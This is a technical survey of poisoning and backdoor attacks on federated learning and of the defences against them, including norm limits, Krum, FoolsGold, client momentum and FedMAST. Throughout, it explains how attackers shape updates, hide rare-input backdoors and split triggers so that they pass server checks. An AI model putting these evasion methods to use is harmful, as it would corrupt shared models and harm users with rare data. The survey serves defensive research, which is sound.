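A lower limit r looks safer because the influence bound is proportional to r. A limit can also help when nobody is attacking. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, trained a model on handwritten characters and counted a run as failed if training accuracy fell by at least half in a single round. No runs failed with 10 clients per round, but 80% failed with 800, because larger rounds were more likely to include a client whose data fitted the current model very badly. Such a client can send an enormous update without being malicious. Shrinking overlong updates to an adaptive limit prevented every failure.

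Tightening the limit on update length stops helping once it affects ordinary honest updates. If the server shrinks all updates to half their usual length, it halves both the malicious contribution and the honest progress per round. If training then takes twice as many rounds, the attackers contribute as much in total as before.

Dropping overlong updates can be worse. Suppose the lengths of 90 honest updates are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Ten malicious clients send updates exactly as long as the limit allows, and the server averages whatever it accepts:

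| Norm limit | Honest updates accepted | Largest malicious contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 90 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 0.15 |
| 1.2 | 63 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 18 | 0.25 |

Lowering the length limit from 3.0 to 1.5 halves the possible harm. Lowering it further increases the harm, because the server drops honest updates while the attackers adjust theirs to fit, and the malicious share of the average grows faster than the permitted length shrinks. The best limit could be lower with a different spread of honest lengths. For example, if a few honest updates are far longer than the rest, a limit that drops only those few reduces the possible harm.

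Those few may well come from the clients with the rarest data. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) compared clients whose data one model could fit with clients whose data conflicted. In both cases, the average update shrank towards zero as training settled. The individual updates also shrank when the data were compatible, but when the data conflicted, the longest ones stopped shrinking and even grew, because the clients' updates still pointed in different directions and cancelled each other out. A server that tightened its limit as the average update got shorter would increasingly reject clients whose data conflicted with the majority's.

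If the model never learns from a group of clients, it continues to fit their data badly, so their updates stay long and keep failing the check.

A small drop in overall accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group. RandEigen reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points when there was no attack, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the removal of some honest outliers. But if a group makes up 1% of the test data, the model could fail on that group completely and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. Lee and colleagues don't report how the losses were distributed. RandEigen can also remove up to about five times the share of updates that the server assumes are malicious, so a server that assumes 5% could lose a quarter of its updates.

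False rejections are a bigger problem when attackers are rare. If 100 of a million participating clients (0.01%) are malicious, a limit that rejects 5% of honest clients removes about 50,000 of them, or 500 for every attacker, even if it catches all 100.

No limit that still allows learning can exclude every harmful update. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that any defence based on detecting outliers or limiting influence must accept backdoor updates that deviate little enough from honest ones. Their argument doesn't establish how effective such a backdoor would be, which depends on how many clients send these updates, for how many rounds, and how strongly honest training counteracts them.

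## Which kinds of attack pass a per-update check?

Harmful updates can pass a fixed rule in at least five ways. In each case, the evidence of harm is in data the rule doesn't check, such as other clients' updates, inputs the server doesn't have, or earlier rounds. A single attack can combine several of these methods.

### Drift inside the honest spread

Honest clients' updates differ, so each parameter has a range of ordinary values. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that malicious clients can do serious damage while staying within or close to that range. They all shift many parameters by a small amount in the same direction. The attacker can estimate the range from the clients it controls, without seeing the honest updates.

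A distance check misses a small shift spread across all of an update's entries. Suppose each of the d entries varies around the honest average with standard deviation σ. A typical honest update then lies about σ√d from the average. A malicious update that shifts every entry by exactly σ also lies σ√d from the average, and one that shifts every entry by half as much lies closer than almost any honest update. A check that accepts typical honest updates will accept both. Baruch and colleagues used a shift of 1.5σ on MNIST, which a tight check might reject, but only 1σ on CIFAR-10.

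As with copies of one honest-looking update, the shared shift survives averaging while the honest deviations mostly cancel.

In the CIFAR-10 test, 20% of the workers were malicious. Plain averaging lost 28% of its accuracy, and three defences that compare updates lost more: 45% for a trimmed mean, 52% for Bulyan and 66% for Krum. These must be relative losses, because the model was 59.6% accurate without an attack. None of the three defences is a per-update check, but the result for plain averaging shows that if such a check accepted every update, accuracy would fall from 59.6% to about 43%.

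Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image. With 24% of workers malicious and very small shifts, plain averaging diluted the backdoor so that it worked on 7.3% of marked CIFAR-10 images, compared with more than 80% under each of the three defences. Plain averaging did not protect against larger shifts. In an MNIST test that allowed shifts of up to one standard deviation, the backdoor worked on every marked image, and accuracy on ordinary images was 95.6%, compared with 96.1% without an attack.

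In these experiments, each of the 51 workers held a random slice of one dataset, which is the easiest case for a defender. Heterogeneous data would make honest updates vary more and leave more room for an attack, although attackers would also find it harder to estimate that variation from the clients they control.

Min-Max and Min-Sum, two of the attacks in EIFFeL's experiments, come from *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021). They limit the malicious update's distance from the honest updates instead of its shift in each parameter. Suppose the honest updates all lie a distance R from their average in nearly perpendicular directions, so that any two are about 1.41R apart. A malicious update at distance x from the average, in another such direction, is about √(x² + R²) from each of them. Min-Max allows this distance to reach about 1.41R, so x can be as large as R. Min-Sum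 gives nearly the same limit. The malicious update is then about as far from the average as an honest one, so a norm ball that accepts the honest updates will probably accept it too.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

A behavioural check can test an update only on the examples the server has. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built backdoors from inputs that a model would normally handle correctly but that rarely or never appear in the training or test data. They call a set of examples "p-edge-case" if every input in it has probability at most p under the ordinary data, where p is small but above zero. One backdoor made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 includes pictures of planes, but none of Southwest's. Another made a digit classifier read the 7s in old Swedish church records as 1s.

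The update leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. If one input in 10,000 is a Southwest plane, a server with 100 clean examples has a 1% chance of holding at least one. A server with 10,000 examples has a 63% chance, but one wrong answer would lower its measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, far below any workable tolerance.

These inputs activate the backdoor without a secret trigger, so ordinary users can set it off by accident. It mainly harms small groups, such as people with uncommon handwriting.

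Wang and colleagues tested five tasks, including image classification and next-word prediction, and found that their backdoors worked when 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. In the data-poisoning version, malicious clients trained normally on a mix of ordinary examples and rare, mislabelled ones. A norm limit that shrank updates that exceeded it slowed this attack, but the backdoor still entered the model over many rounds. An attacker who also controlled the training software could keep each update within the limit from the start.

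Honest clients that hold the same rare inputs with correct labels weaken the backdoor, because their training partly erases it. The attack was still fairly strong when honest clients held half of the rare examples. Testing updates on clients' data, as SLVR does, could help, but only if a committee member holds some of these rare inputs with correct labels.

A stricter distance rule would also reject honest clients with rare data. In one experiment, an honest client held 588 extra photographs of WOW Airlines planes, all correctly labelled. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the model then did badly on WOW planes. A tight norm ball would probably have rejected the same client.

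### Is detection hard in general?

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoors are hard to detect even in theory. Their proofs are useful, but the assumptions are narrow.

One theorem connects backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. It assumes a fully connected network with ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, and weight matrices of norm at most 1. At some layer, the network's internal activations for all the ordinary and rare examples must also be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose that altering each of k rare inputs by less than ε would produce the label the attacker wants. Then some change to that one layer's weights gives the unaltered rare inputs those labels and leaves the outputs on the ordinary examples exactly as they were.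 The size of the change is at most

ε √k / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of activations. It is close to zero when the activations are almost dependent. With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and ρ = 2, the bound is 0.5. A model that is easy to fool with small changes to its inputs may therefore need only a small change to its weights, which could pass a norm limit.

The independence assumption limits how many inputs the theorem can cover. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 independent activations, so the theorem can't cover all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images there. But it could cover a server's 100 clean examples and a few hundred rare inputs. In that case, there is a backdoor that leaves the outputs on all the server's examples unchanged, so no accuracy or loss check on those examples could find it.

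Wang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a ReLU network gives the correct output for every input in [0, 1]ⁿ, where n is the number of values in an input. This holds even if the defender knows all the correct outputs. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network whose output is zero everywhere unless the puzzle has a solution. A fast detector that was always right could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

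This result concerns the worst case. Assuming 3-SAT has no fast solution, the proof rules out a fast detector that is right about every network, but not one that finds most backdoors. A practical detector doesn't need to catch tiny differences or every backdoor, and it will rarely have to check a network built from a 3-SAT problem.

Another proposition concerns detectors that search for a backdoor by following gradients. For inputs uniformly distributed over [0, 1]ⁿ, it constructs two functions whose values and slopes differ only in one region, so a search that starts outside that region gets no sign that it exists. The printed proof includes in the region every input whose entries average at least 1/2, which is half of all inputs rather than the exponentially small share intended. Raising the threshold to 3/4 repairs the proof by reducing the share to at most e^(−n/8), or about 10⁻⁵⁴ for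 n = 1,000. The repaired proposition shows that such a pair of functions exists, but gives little indication of how often trained networks contain backdoors this well hidden.

### Attacks divided among clients

Colluding clients can divide a harmful update into parts that each pass a per-update check. Suppose an update has norm 4, spread evenly over four separate blocks of parameters. Four clients could each send one block, and each part would have norm 2, because √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4. A norm limit of 2 rejects the whole update but accepts all four parts, which add up to the same vector.

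Attackers can also divide a backdoor's trigger among clients. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes how the Distributed Backdoor Attack (Chulin Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives each malicious client part of the trigger pattern. The complete backdoor forms when the server combines their updates. A server that tests one update at a time might see only a weak response, even if it knows the full trigger.

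One attacker can do the same with many fake accounts, because a norm limit applies to each account separately. The operator has to make fake accounts hard to create, for example by requiring each device to prove that it runs genuine software. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already have adequate protection, and argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning.

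### Small pushes over many rounds

A per-update check doesn't consider a client's earlier updates, so it can miss damage that builds up over many rounds. Suppose the server rejects any update that would lower the model's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points if applied alone. A malicious update that would lower it by 2 points passes, and after averaging it lowers the shared model's accuracy by 0.2 points. If honest training didn't repair the damage, 50 such rounds would lower accuracy by 10 points, and every update would still pass because the server always compares it with the current, already damaged model.

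Honest training is less effective at removing backdoors than at repairing damage to general accuracy. Wang and colleagues varied how often a malicious client took part, from every round to one round in 100. When the client took part less often, the backdoor took longer to enter the model, but it still did if training ran for long enough. Most of their tasks had 10 clients per round, so one malicious update in 100 rounds is 0.1% of all updates in those tasks.

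A server could look for a gradual attack by tracking each client's updates over time. FedMAST, a defence proposed by Subramanian and colleagues, keeps a running record of the direction in which each client's updates change certain properties of the model. This tracking requires each client to have a stable identifier and participate repeatedly, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

### Updates shaped to the rule

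An attacker that knows the rule can send an update that just satisfies it. Fenaux and colleagues tested how much this helps, using a ResNet18 image classifier, CIFAR-10 and 20 clients. Their attacker knew the defence and its settings and saw every honest update before sending its own. For each defence they looked for the smallest number of malicious clients that could break it, which apparently meant an attack success rate above 50%. The results are averages over three runs:

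| Defence | How it works | Malicious clients needed | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate with 8 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain average | 1 | 99.62% | 83.02% | 99.99% |
| Norm bounding | Limits each update's length | 1 | 90.49% | 87.93% | 99.97% |
| Krum | Compares updates | 1 | 97.34% | 78.85% | 99.98% |
| CSFT | Retrains the combined model on clean data | 1 | 87.47% | 79.01% | 98.70% |
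| Median of means | Compares averages of random groups | 2 | 99.81% | 83.49% | 99.99% |
| Robust median of means | Repeats this with new groups | 2 | 99.81% | 83.80% | 99.98% |
| FLAME | Compares updates, limits length, adds noise | 2 | 55.61% | 82.16% | 98.25% |
| Multi-Metrics | Compares updates on three measures | 4 | 98.86% | 76.16% | 99.30% |

Norm bounding is the only per-update rule in the table. It shrinks overlong updates instead of dropping them, but that probably makes little difference here, because the attacker's update was exactly as long as the limit allowed, so a rule that drops overlong updates would also have accepted it. Compared with no defence, the limit lowered the attack success rate by only 9 percentage points. Fenaux and colleagues report that one malicious client was enough for the attack to succeed at any limit that still let the model learn properly.

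Seeing the honest updates helps the attacker more in some rows than in others. An attacker exploiting norm bounding mainly needs to know the limit, so hiding the honest updates would probably change that result little. Which update Krum selects depends on everyone's updates, and the attacker used them to simulate the selection in advance.

Fenaux and colleagues also designed attacks against six other defences but did not test them. Two of these defences are combinations that include a component Fenaux and colleagues had already broken or expected to fail in the same way. The other four, MARS, MASA, BART-FL and AlignIns, rely on detecting outliers. The researchers expected these four to fail as Krum and Multi-Metrics had, which is plausible but needs to be tested.

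A newer experiment supports the prediction for AlignIns. Subramanian and colleagues built an attack to evade FedMAST, using an attacker who knew how FedMAST worked but could not see the honest updates, the server's current thresholds or its stored history. Over 200 rounds, the attack success rate was 100% against plain averaging, 99.67% against Multi-Krum (a version of Krum that averages several updates), 99.53% against AlignIns, 32.84% against FLAME and 1.53% against FedMAST. Subramanian and colleagues also designed FedMAST, so others might build a stronger attack against it. These results show that an attack can work without the full view that Fenaux and colleagues assume.

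Fenaux and colleagues did not test a norm ball, cosine test or accuracy check with a fixed reference. Those checks restrict direction or behaviour as well as length, so an attacker might have to weaken the backdoor more to pass them, though how much more is an open question.

### Which attackers are realistic?

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) found, in Wang and colleagues' summary, that norm limits and a little added noise largely stopped model-replacement backdoors, in which one client multiplies its update until it overwrites the shared model. Norm limits are best suited to this attack because it depends on a very long update. Work on rare-input backdoors a year later showed that an attacker could instead stay within the limit and take more time.

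Simple limits also did well in 2021 tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, who estimated that at most 0.1% of clients would be malicious in a realistic attack. In most of their tests of robust methods, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when 1% of clients were malicious. Norm bounding did as well as more complicated defences, and it didn't lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data when there was no attack. But the tests covered only untargeted poisoning, so they don't contradict the backdoor results of Wang and colleagues or Fenaux and colleagues.

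Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, partly on grounds of cost, that an attacker would control only a small share of clients. They estimate that a phone an attacker could buy and break into costs about $25. At that price, 0.01% of Gboard's clients (100,000 phones) would cost $2.5 million before the attacker pays any engineers, and a quarter of the clients would cost more than $6 billion. They add that engineers with such skills could make money more directly, for instance by stealing bank logins.

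By the same arithmetic, a small app would be cheaper to attack. With a million users, 0.01% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500, and 1% would cost $250,000. An operator should therefore work out the cost of a given share for its own service instead of using the 0.01% figure from a network the size of Gboard.

A backdoor can also succeed with a tiny share of malicious clients or updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached 50% success with 8 compromised clients out of 80,000, or 0.01%. Their attack relied on scaled-up updates in an undefended system, so a norm limit would make it much harder. Wang and colleagues' slowest attacker supplied about 0.1% of all updates, which matches the ceiling Shejwalkar and colleagues give for data poisoning, but it supplied one of only 10 updates in the rounds it joined. In production rounds with 1,000 clients, the same share would mean about one malicious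 update per round, each with far less weight.

For a large phone network, it is probably most suitable to assume that the attacker controls a small share of clients, has a good idea of the checking rule and cannot see the honest updates. A limit on each update's norm is well worth having there because it stops one phone from ruining a round. The attacker could still plant a backdoor that affects only rare inputs, or push the model slowly over many rounds.

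In a group of 20 hospitals or banks, one compromised member is already 5% of the clients. The number of malicious clients in Fenaux and colleagues' experiments is therefore realistic for this setting, although a compromised hospital would not normally see the other members' updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found untargeted data poisoning completely ineffective there, even with plain averaging. An attacker who does break into one member's system could still plant a backdoor.

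The assumption that an attacker sees everything is fairly realistic for open training runs. Gauntlet's contributors upload their updates to public storage, so a contributor who submits late may be able to read others' updates before the deadline. Covenant-72B combined about 17 updates per round, so each contributor had a weight of about 6%, close to the 5% of one client in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. Anyone may join, so an attacker doesn't need to buy and break into phones.

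### What information would reveal each attack

| Kind of attack | What the check sees | What information would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift inside the honest spread | An update of ordinary length, at an ordinary distance from the reference | The round's other updates, if the malicious ones share an unusual direction |
| Backdoor on rare inputs | Normal results on the server's clean examples | Correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs |
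| Attack divided among clients or false identities | Several acceptable updates, each with little sign of harm | The combined update, or evidence that one person controls several accounts |
| Small push over many rounds | One small change to the current model | The client's earlier updates, or an older copy of the model |
| Update shaped to the rule | A passing score | A different measurement that the attacker can't satisfy without giving up most of the harm |

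## What does comparing updates across clients and rounds add?

A server that compares updates can detect several clients pushing the model in the same unusual direction, or one client pushing it the same way round after round. Some of the best-known methods treat close agreement between clients as reassuring, while others treat it as suspicious.

### Krum trusts the crowd

Suppose m of n clients are malicious. Krum works in three steps:

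1. For each update, compute the squared distance to every other update.
2. Add up the n − m − 2 smallest of these distances. The total is the update's score.
3. Use the update with the lowest score as the result of the round.

Let five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, with m = 1. Each score then adds up two squared distances:

| Update | Two nearest updates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
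| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 5.0 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 14.44 + 15.21 = 29.65 |

The updates 1.0 and 1.1 tie. Blanchard and colleagues break ties by choosing the client with the smallest identifier, so Krum returns 1.0 if the clients are numbered in this order. The four honest updates average 1.05, and the plain average of all five is 1.84.

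Krum ignores distant updates because two colluding clients could exploit a rule that counted them. Suppose five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, one malicious client sends 114.5 and another sends 20, which is the average of all seven. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to the updates, so a rule that counted every distance would choose 20. Krum counts only each update's three nearest neighbours here, so 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 tie for the lowest score, and Krum again returns 1.0.

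Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's result points in roughly the right direction on average if there are more than 2m + 2 clients, m of them malicious, and the honest updates come from one distribution with little noise. With 10 malicious clients among 100, their formula requires the noise to be about 1/21 as long as the true gradient. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Yan and colleagues, the noise was about seven times as long as the part of the updates that clients had in common. The proof therefore gives little assurance for ordinary federated training, unless clients use much larger batches.

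*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves a more general bound for a slightly altered Krum. The bound holds whenever fewer than half of the clients are malicious. With 10 malicious clients among 100, the distance between the output and the honest updates' average is at most about 2.6 times those updates' typical spread. Even a randomly chosen honest update would be about one spread from the average, because it hasn't been averaged with anything.

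Multi-Krum recovers some of that lost averaging by combining several low-scoring updates. It scores each update separately and doesn't judge the chosen set as a whole. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (2026) points out that a malicious update close to its neighbours is therefore still selected.

### FoolsGold distrusts close agreement

FoolsGold, introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), targets one attacker operating many accounts. The server adds up each client's past updates and finds the other client whose total points in the most similar direction. Leaving out some later rescaling, client i's weight is

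1 − (largest cosine similarity between client i and any other client)

with negative similarities counted as 0. The server doesn't need to estimate how many clients are malicious.

Suppose three of ten updates, all of length 1, are identical malicious copies. The seven honest updates are at right angles to one another and to the copies, so the squared distance between any two updates is 2, except between copies, where it is 0. Krum with m = 3 scores each update by adding up its five smallest squared distances to the others, and chooses the update with the lowest score. An honest update scores 5 × 2 = 10 and a malicious one scores 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6, so Krum chooses a malicious update. FoolsGold gives the copies weight 0 and the honest clients weight 1.

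In the earlier example, nine of ten clients send 1 and one sends −100. Krum chooses a 1. In this simplified form, FoolsGold gives the nine honest clients weight 0 because their updates are identical, and leaves the −100 at full weight.

Clustering methods usually favour the same updates as Krum. They group similar updates and keep the largest group, on the assumption that most clients are honest. But in the example with three copies, the only tight group is the malicious one. A server can require the trusted group to contain more than half of the clients, but then this round has no trusted group.

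*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested FoolsGold with 20 clients, four of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, a standard backdoor worked on 0.28% of marked images when all clients' data came from one distribution, and on 70.43% when the data were heterogeneous. FoolsGold might be expected to do worse in the first case, because honest clients with similar data resemble each other. But in the second case the malicious clients' own data also differed, which probably made their updates less alike.

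FoolsGold also needs a lot of computation and memory in large networks. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients, and that the server has to store their histories. With 10,000 clients and the 1.66-million-parameter classifier from McMahan and colleagues, the server would have to compare about 50 million pairs and store about 66 GB of totals.

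### Why a server needs to remember who sent what

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that methods with no memory of earlier rounds can fail however long training runs. Their theorem covers any method whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the client names on the updates in every round. This includes Krum, medians, trimmed means, and a fixed per-update check followed by a plain average.

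For any such method, there is a training problem on which the expected error stays at or above a constant multiple of

(m/n) σ² / μ

Here σ² is an upper bound on the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The problem is easy because the loss has only one minimum. The theorem also requires the number of malicious clients, m, to be at least 4(1 + log t), where t is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, m must be at least 32.

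Attackers can imitate the random variation in honest clients' updates. Suppose there are 1,000 clients. In the first situation, all are honest, and each has a 5% chance per round of drawing unusual data and sending 20 instead of 0, so the correct average is 1. In the second, 900 honest clients always send 0, while 100 malicious clients arrange for about 50 of their group to send 20 each round and the rest to send 0. The number sending 20 varies randomly as in the first situation, but the correct average is 0. A server that ignores which client sent each update receives the same mix of numbers in both situations, so its estimate of the average must be off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

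If the server knows which client sent each update, it can tell the two situations apart. After 100 rounds in the first situation, each client has sent an update of 20 about five times. In the second, 900 clients have never sent one, and the other 100 have each sent it about 50 times.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a simple form of memory called client momentum. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

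new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × latest gradient

The noise in honest updates varies from round to round, so averaging over rounds cancels most of it but preserves a constant shift. With β = 0.9, the standard deviation of independent noise falls from 1 to about 0.23. A constant shift of 1, the size Baruch and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, therefore goes from one standard deviation to more than four. A malicious client can still send any vector, but it has to use a smaller shift to stay within the spread of honest updates.

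Combined with a suitable robust aggregation rule, momentum lets the average squared gradient, a measure of how far training is from settling, shrink towards zero as the number of rounds T grows. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the bound is

√((σ²/T) × (1/n + m/n))

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, momentum generally improved all five of the aggregation rules that Karimireddy and colleagues tried, including Krum.

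Averaging gradients over time can improve accuracy under attack, but averaging over too long a period can reduce it. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) reports that accuracy under an adaptive attack was 73.4% without averaging, 82.7% when each new gradient had a weight of 0.3, and 51.0% when that weight was 0.03, which gives older gradients more influence. The experiment used one image classifier, so the best weight may differ elsewhere.

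Comparing updates across rounds also requires the malicious clients to stay the same. If the attacker can control a different group each round, the impossibility result applies to every method, with or without memory. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) tested momentum against such an attacker, using three workers and 3,000 rounds, and the error levelled off above the optimum at every momentum setting. Registering participants helps because it stops an attacker from discarding a bad record by opening a new account, but it doesn't help in a phone network where each device takes part only once.

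### Three recent designs

Abacha and colleagues' FedSurrogate combines clustering with a record of each client. It picks the five layers in which clients' updates differ most in direction and clusters the updates on those layers alone. A second stage re-examines both trusted and suspected clients, using a score averaged over earlier rounds. The server then replaces the five layers of each rejected update with those of the most similar trusted client and gives the result a weight of 0.3.

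With 20% of clients malicious, FedSurrogate rejected between 1.1% and 9.1% of honest updates across four image datasets and three backdoor attacks. FLAME, the nearest comparably effective method, rejected 31% to 32%. The attack success rate under FedSurrogate stayed below 2.1%, and average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.7%, compared with 90.1% for plain averaging under the same attacks. FoolsGold did better against one attack on CIFAR-100, where it caught 99.8% of malicious clients and flagged 1.0% of honest ones, compared with 98.8% and 7.9% for FedSurrogate.

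Abacha and colleagues also tested three attacks by someone with full knowledge of the defence. One poisoned only the layers most useful for the backdoor, and the other two trained the malicious update to resemble an honest one. Attack success was at most 2.54%, but false rejections rose to 16.4% in one case. This is better evidence than most defences have, although the same team designed two of the three attacks. The paper describes high alignment scores as a sign of honesty, yet its rules demote clients with high scores and rescue those with low ones, so the method needs clarifying before others repeat the tests.

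FedMAST, from Subramanian and colleagues, combines structural, historical and spectral measurements of each update. The structural measurements cover the update's length, direction and distribution across layers, and some are paired so that disguising one tends to disturb the other. The historical measurements compare the update with previously accepted ones. The spectral measurements record how far each layer's change is concentrated in a few directions, and whether that concentration drifts across the rounds in which a client takes part.

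Across six backdoor attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.51%. The kind of evidence that worked depended on the attack. Against an attack that aligned each layer with honest updates, the spectral evidence flagged 89% of malicious updates, while no other kind flagged more than 1.8%. Removing the spectral evidence raised that attack's success rate from 1.18% to 24.14%. Against another attack, 3DFed, the spectral evidence flagged no malicious updates, while the structural and historical evidence flagged all of them.

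The main tests gave FedMAST the advantage of a stored history of 50 attack-free rounds. When Subramanian and colleagues removed that history and attacked from the first round, the server accepted malicious updates in both warm-up rounds, and attack success briefly reached about 20%. The server rejected all 98 later malicious updates. The attacker described earlier, who knew FedMAST's method but not its thresholds or stored records, also failed. Subramanian and colleagues leave for future work attacks aimed directly at the spectral records and attackers who change identity.

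CustodianFL is designed to avoid disturbing rounds that have no attack. In its basic version, described in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the server compares each client's model with the last shared model and with that client's previous model. If any cosine similarity falls below 0.5, the server then measures every model's distance from the last shared model and removes any whose distance is more than half a standard deviation above the mean. The server can also prove to the clients that it followed these steps. For a ResNet-56 classifier, the proof took 100 seconds to produce and 3 milliseconds to check, but it covered only one layer.

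The first stage looks easy to evade. It compares whole models instead of updates, and a client's model is mostly the shared model it started from. The cosine between the two can fall below 0.5 only if the update is at least 87% as long as the shared model, measured on the layer the server uses. A false alarm would also be harmful, because about 31% of honest models lie more than half a standard deviation above the mean if honest distances follow a normal distribution.

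In their adaptive test, Han and colleagues replace the stored models with a reference that Multi-Krum computes from the current round, which removes the comparison across rounds. They don't describe the adaptive attack, and they report only ordinary accuracy, which a backdoor would leave almost unchanged. The test is therefore weak evidence that CustodianFL resists an attacker who knows how it works.

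### Honest clients who look like outliers

Methods that favour updates close to the majority can fail without any attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Krum, the entry-by-entry median and the geometric median learned only the two most common digits and stopped at about 75% accuracy. Gradients computed from the same digit lie close together, so these rules favoured the largest groups. Using a single image for each gradient is an extreme case, but a federated model with a few common kinds of user and many rare ones has a similar problem.

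Comparing updates across clients and rounds doesn't prevent honest updates from being rejected. FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates in its six main tests, and up to 29% when Subramanian and colleagues made the data more heterogeneous. It repeatedly rejected updates from the same clients. Five of the 100 data partitions had 69.2% of their honest updates rejected, compared with 13.5% overall. In one test, the researchers examined the worst-affected clients and found that these clients' mix of labels was not especially unusual, so an operator could not have identified them in advance from the labels alone.

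### When the majority is not honest

Krum tolerates at most three malicious clients in a round of ten. If 20% of a large client population is malicious, about 12% of randomly drawn rounds will contain four or more malicious clients. FedSurrogate kept attack success below 1.6% when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but attack success reached 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

A trustworthy history of updates can partly replace an honest majority of clients. FedMAST held attack success to 8.15% when five of the ten clients in each round were malicious, probably because it could compare their updates with those from earlier, attack-free rounds. Per-update checks don't need an honest majority either.

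### Comparison conflicts with secrecy

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that these methods compare. BREA, which was much slower than EIFFeL in the timings by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, can still run Krum. Clients split their updates into secret shares and use them to compute the distance between every pair of updates. The server reconstructs the distances, selects updates with Multi-Krum, and recovers only the sum of those selected. The computation grows with the cube of the number of clients, so doubling the clients multiplies it by eight.

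BREA also shows the server the distance between every pair of client updates. These distances show which clients have similar updates, and they can reveal more if the server colludes with some of the clients. Suppose an honest client's hidden update is (3, 4), and two colluding clients submit (0, 0) and (1, 0). The squared distances are 25 and 20. Their difference, 5, is always one less than twice the hidden update's first entry, so the server learns that this entry is 3. Each further colluding client can expose another entry, and in a keyboard model one entry may be enough to reveal a word the user typed.

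The server can get some benefits of memory without these comparisons. Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping, in which the server limits each client's difference from the previous round's aggregate, v, to a maximum length τ and averages the results. If clients do the clipping themselves, the server needs only a sum. Each client would then have to prove that its clipped update lies within τ of v, because a malicious client might skip the clipping. This is the norm bound that EIFFeL already enforces, but centred on v. Momentum makes the check more useful because honest clients' running averages vary less than their individual updates, so the operator can choose a smaller τ.

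Like FedMAST's records, client momentum needs clients that take part repeatedly. Its proven guarantee is also loose. The guarantee covers up to 10% malicious clients, and at that share it allows an error about 20 times the typical distance between honest updates, although Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. The server still can't detect whether several clients sent the same vector, so colluding clients can all push in one direction as far as the smaller ball allows.

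## What can be done to the aggregate, and how do the two layers combine?

Under secure aggregation the server can't compare updates, but it can use their sum. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that in EIFFeL the server sees the aggregate and the resulting model in the clear. It can therefore alter the aggregate before applying it, or test or retrain the new model, without knowing what any one client sent. Such defences can reduce the combined effect of colluding clients, which per-update checks miss. Several work only if no single client can add too much to the sum, and a norm limit on each update ensures that.

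### Keeping only the largest entries

In SparseFed, the server changes only a few of the model's parameters in each round. Leaving out a momentum step, the method of Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, works like this:

1. Each client trains on its own data and shrinks its update to a maximum length L.
2. The server averages the updates and adds the average to a store of changes it has not yet applied.
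3. The server applies the k entries of the store that are furthest from zero, then resets those entries to zero. The others stay in the store.

Suppose the average is (0.5, −0.4, 0.1, 0.05) and k = 2. The server applies 0.5 and −0.4 and stores the rest. Panda and colleagues expect attackers to need to change different parameters from the ones honest clients are changing, so the attackers' entries should rarely be among the largest. But because the server adds the stored entries to later averages, SparseFed only delays a steady push that honest clients don't cancel. If every round produced the same average, the third entry would reach 0.5 in the fifth round, and the server would apply it.

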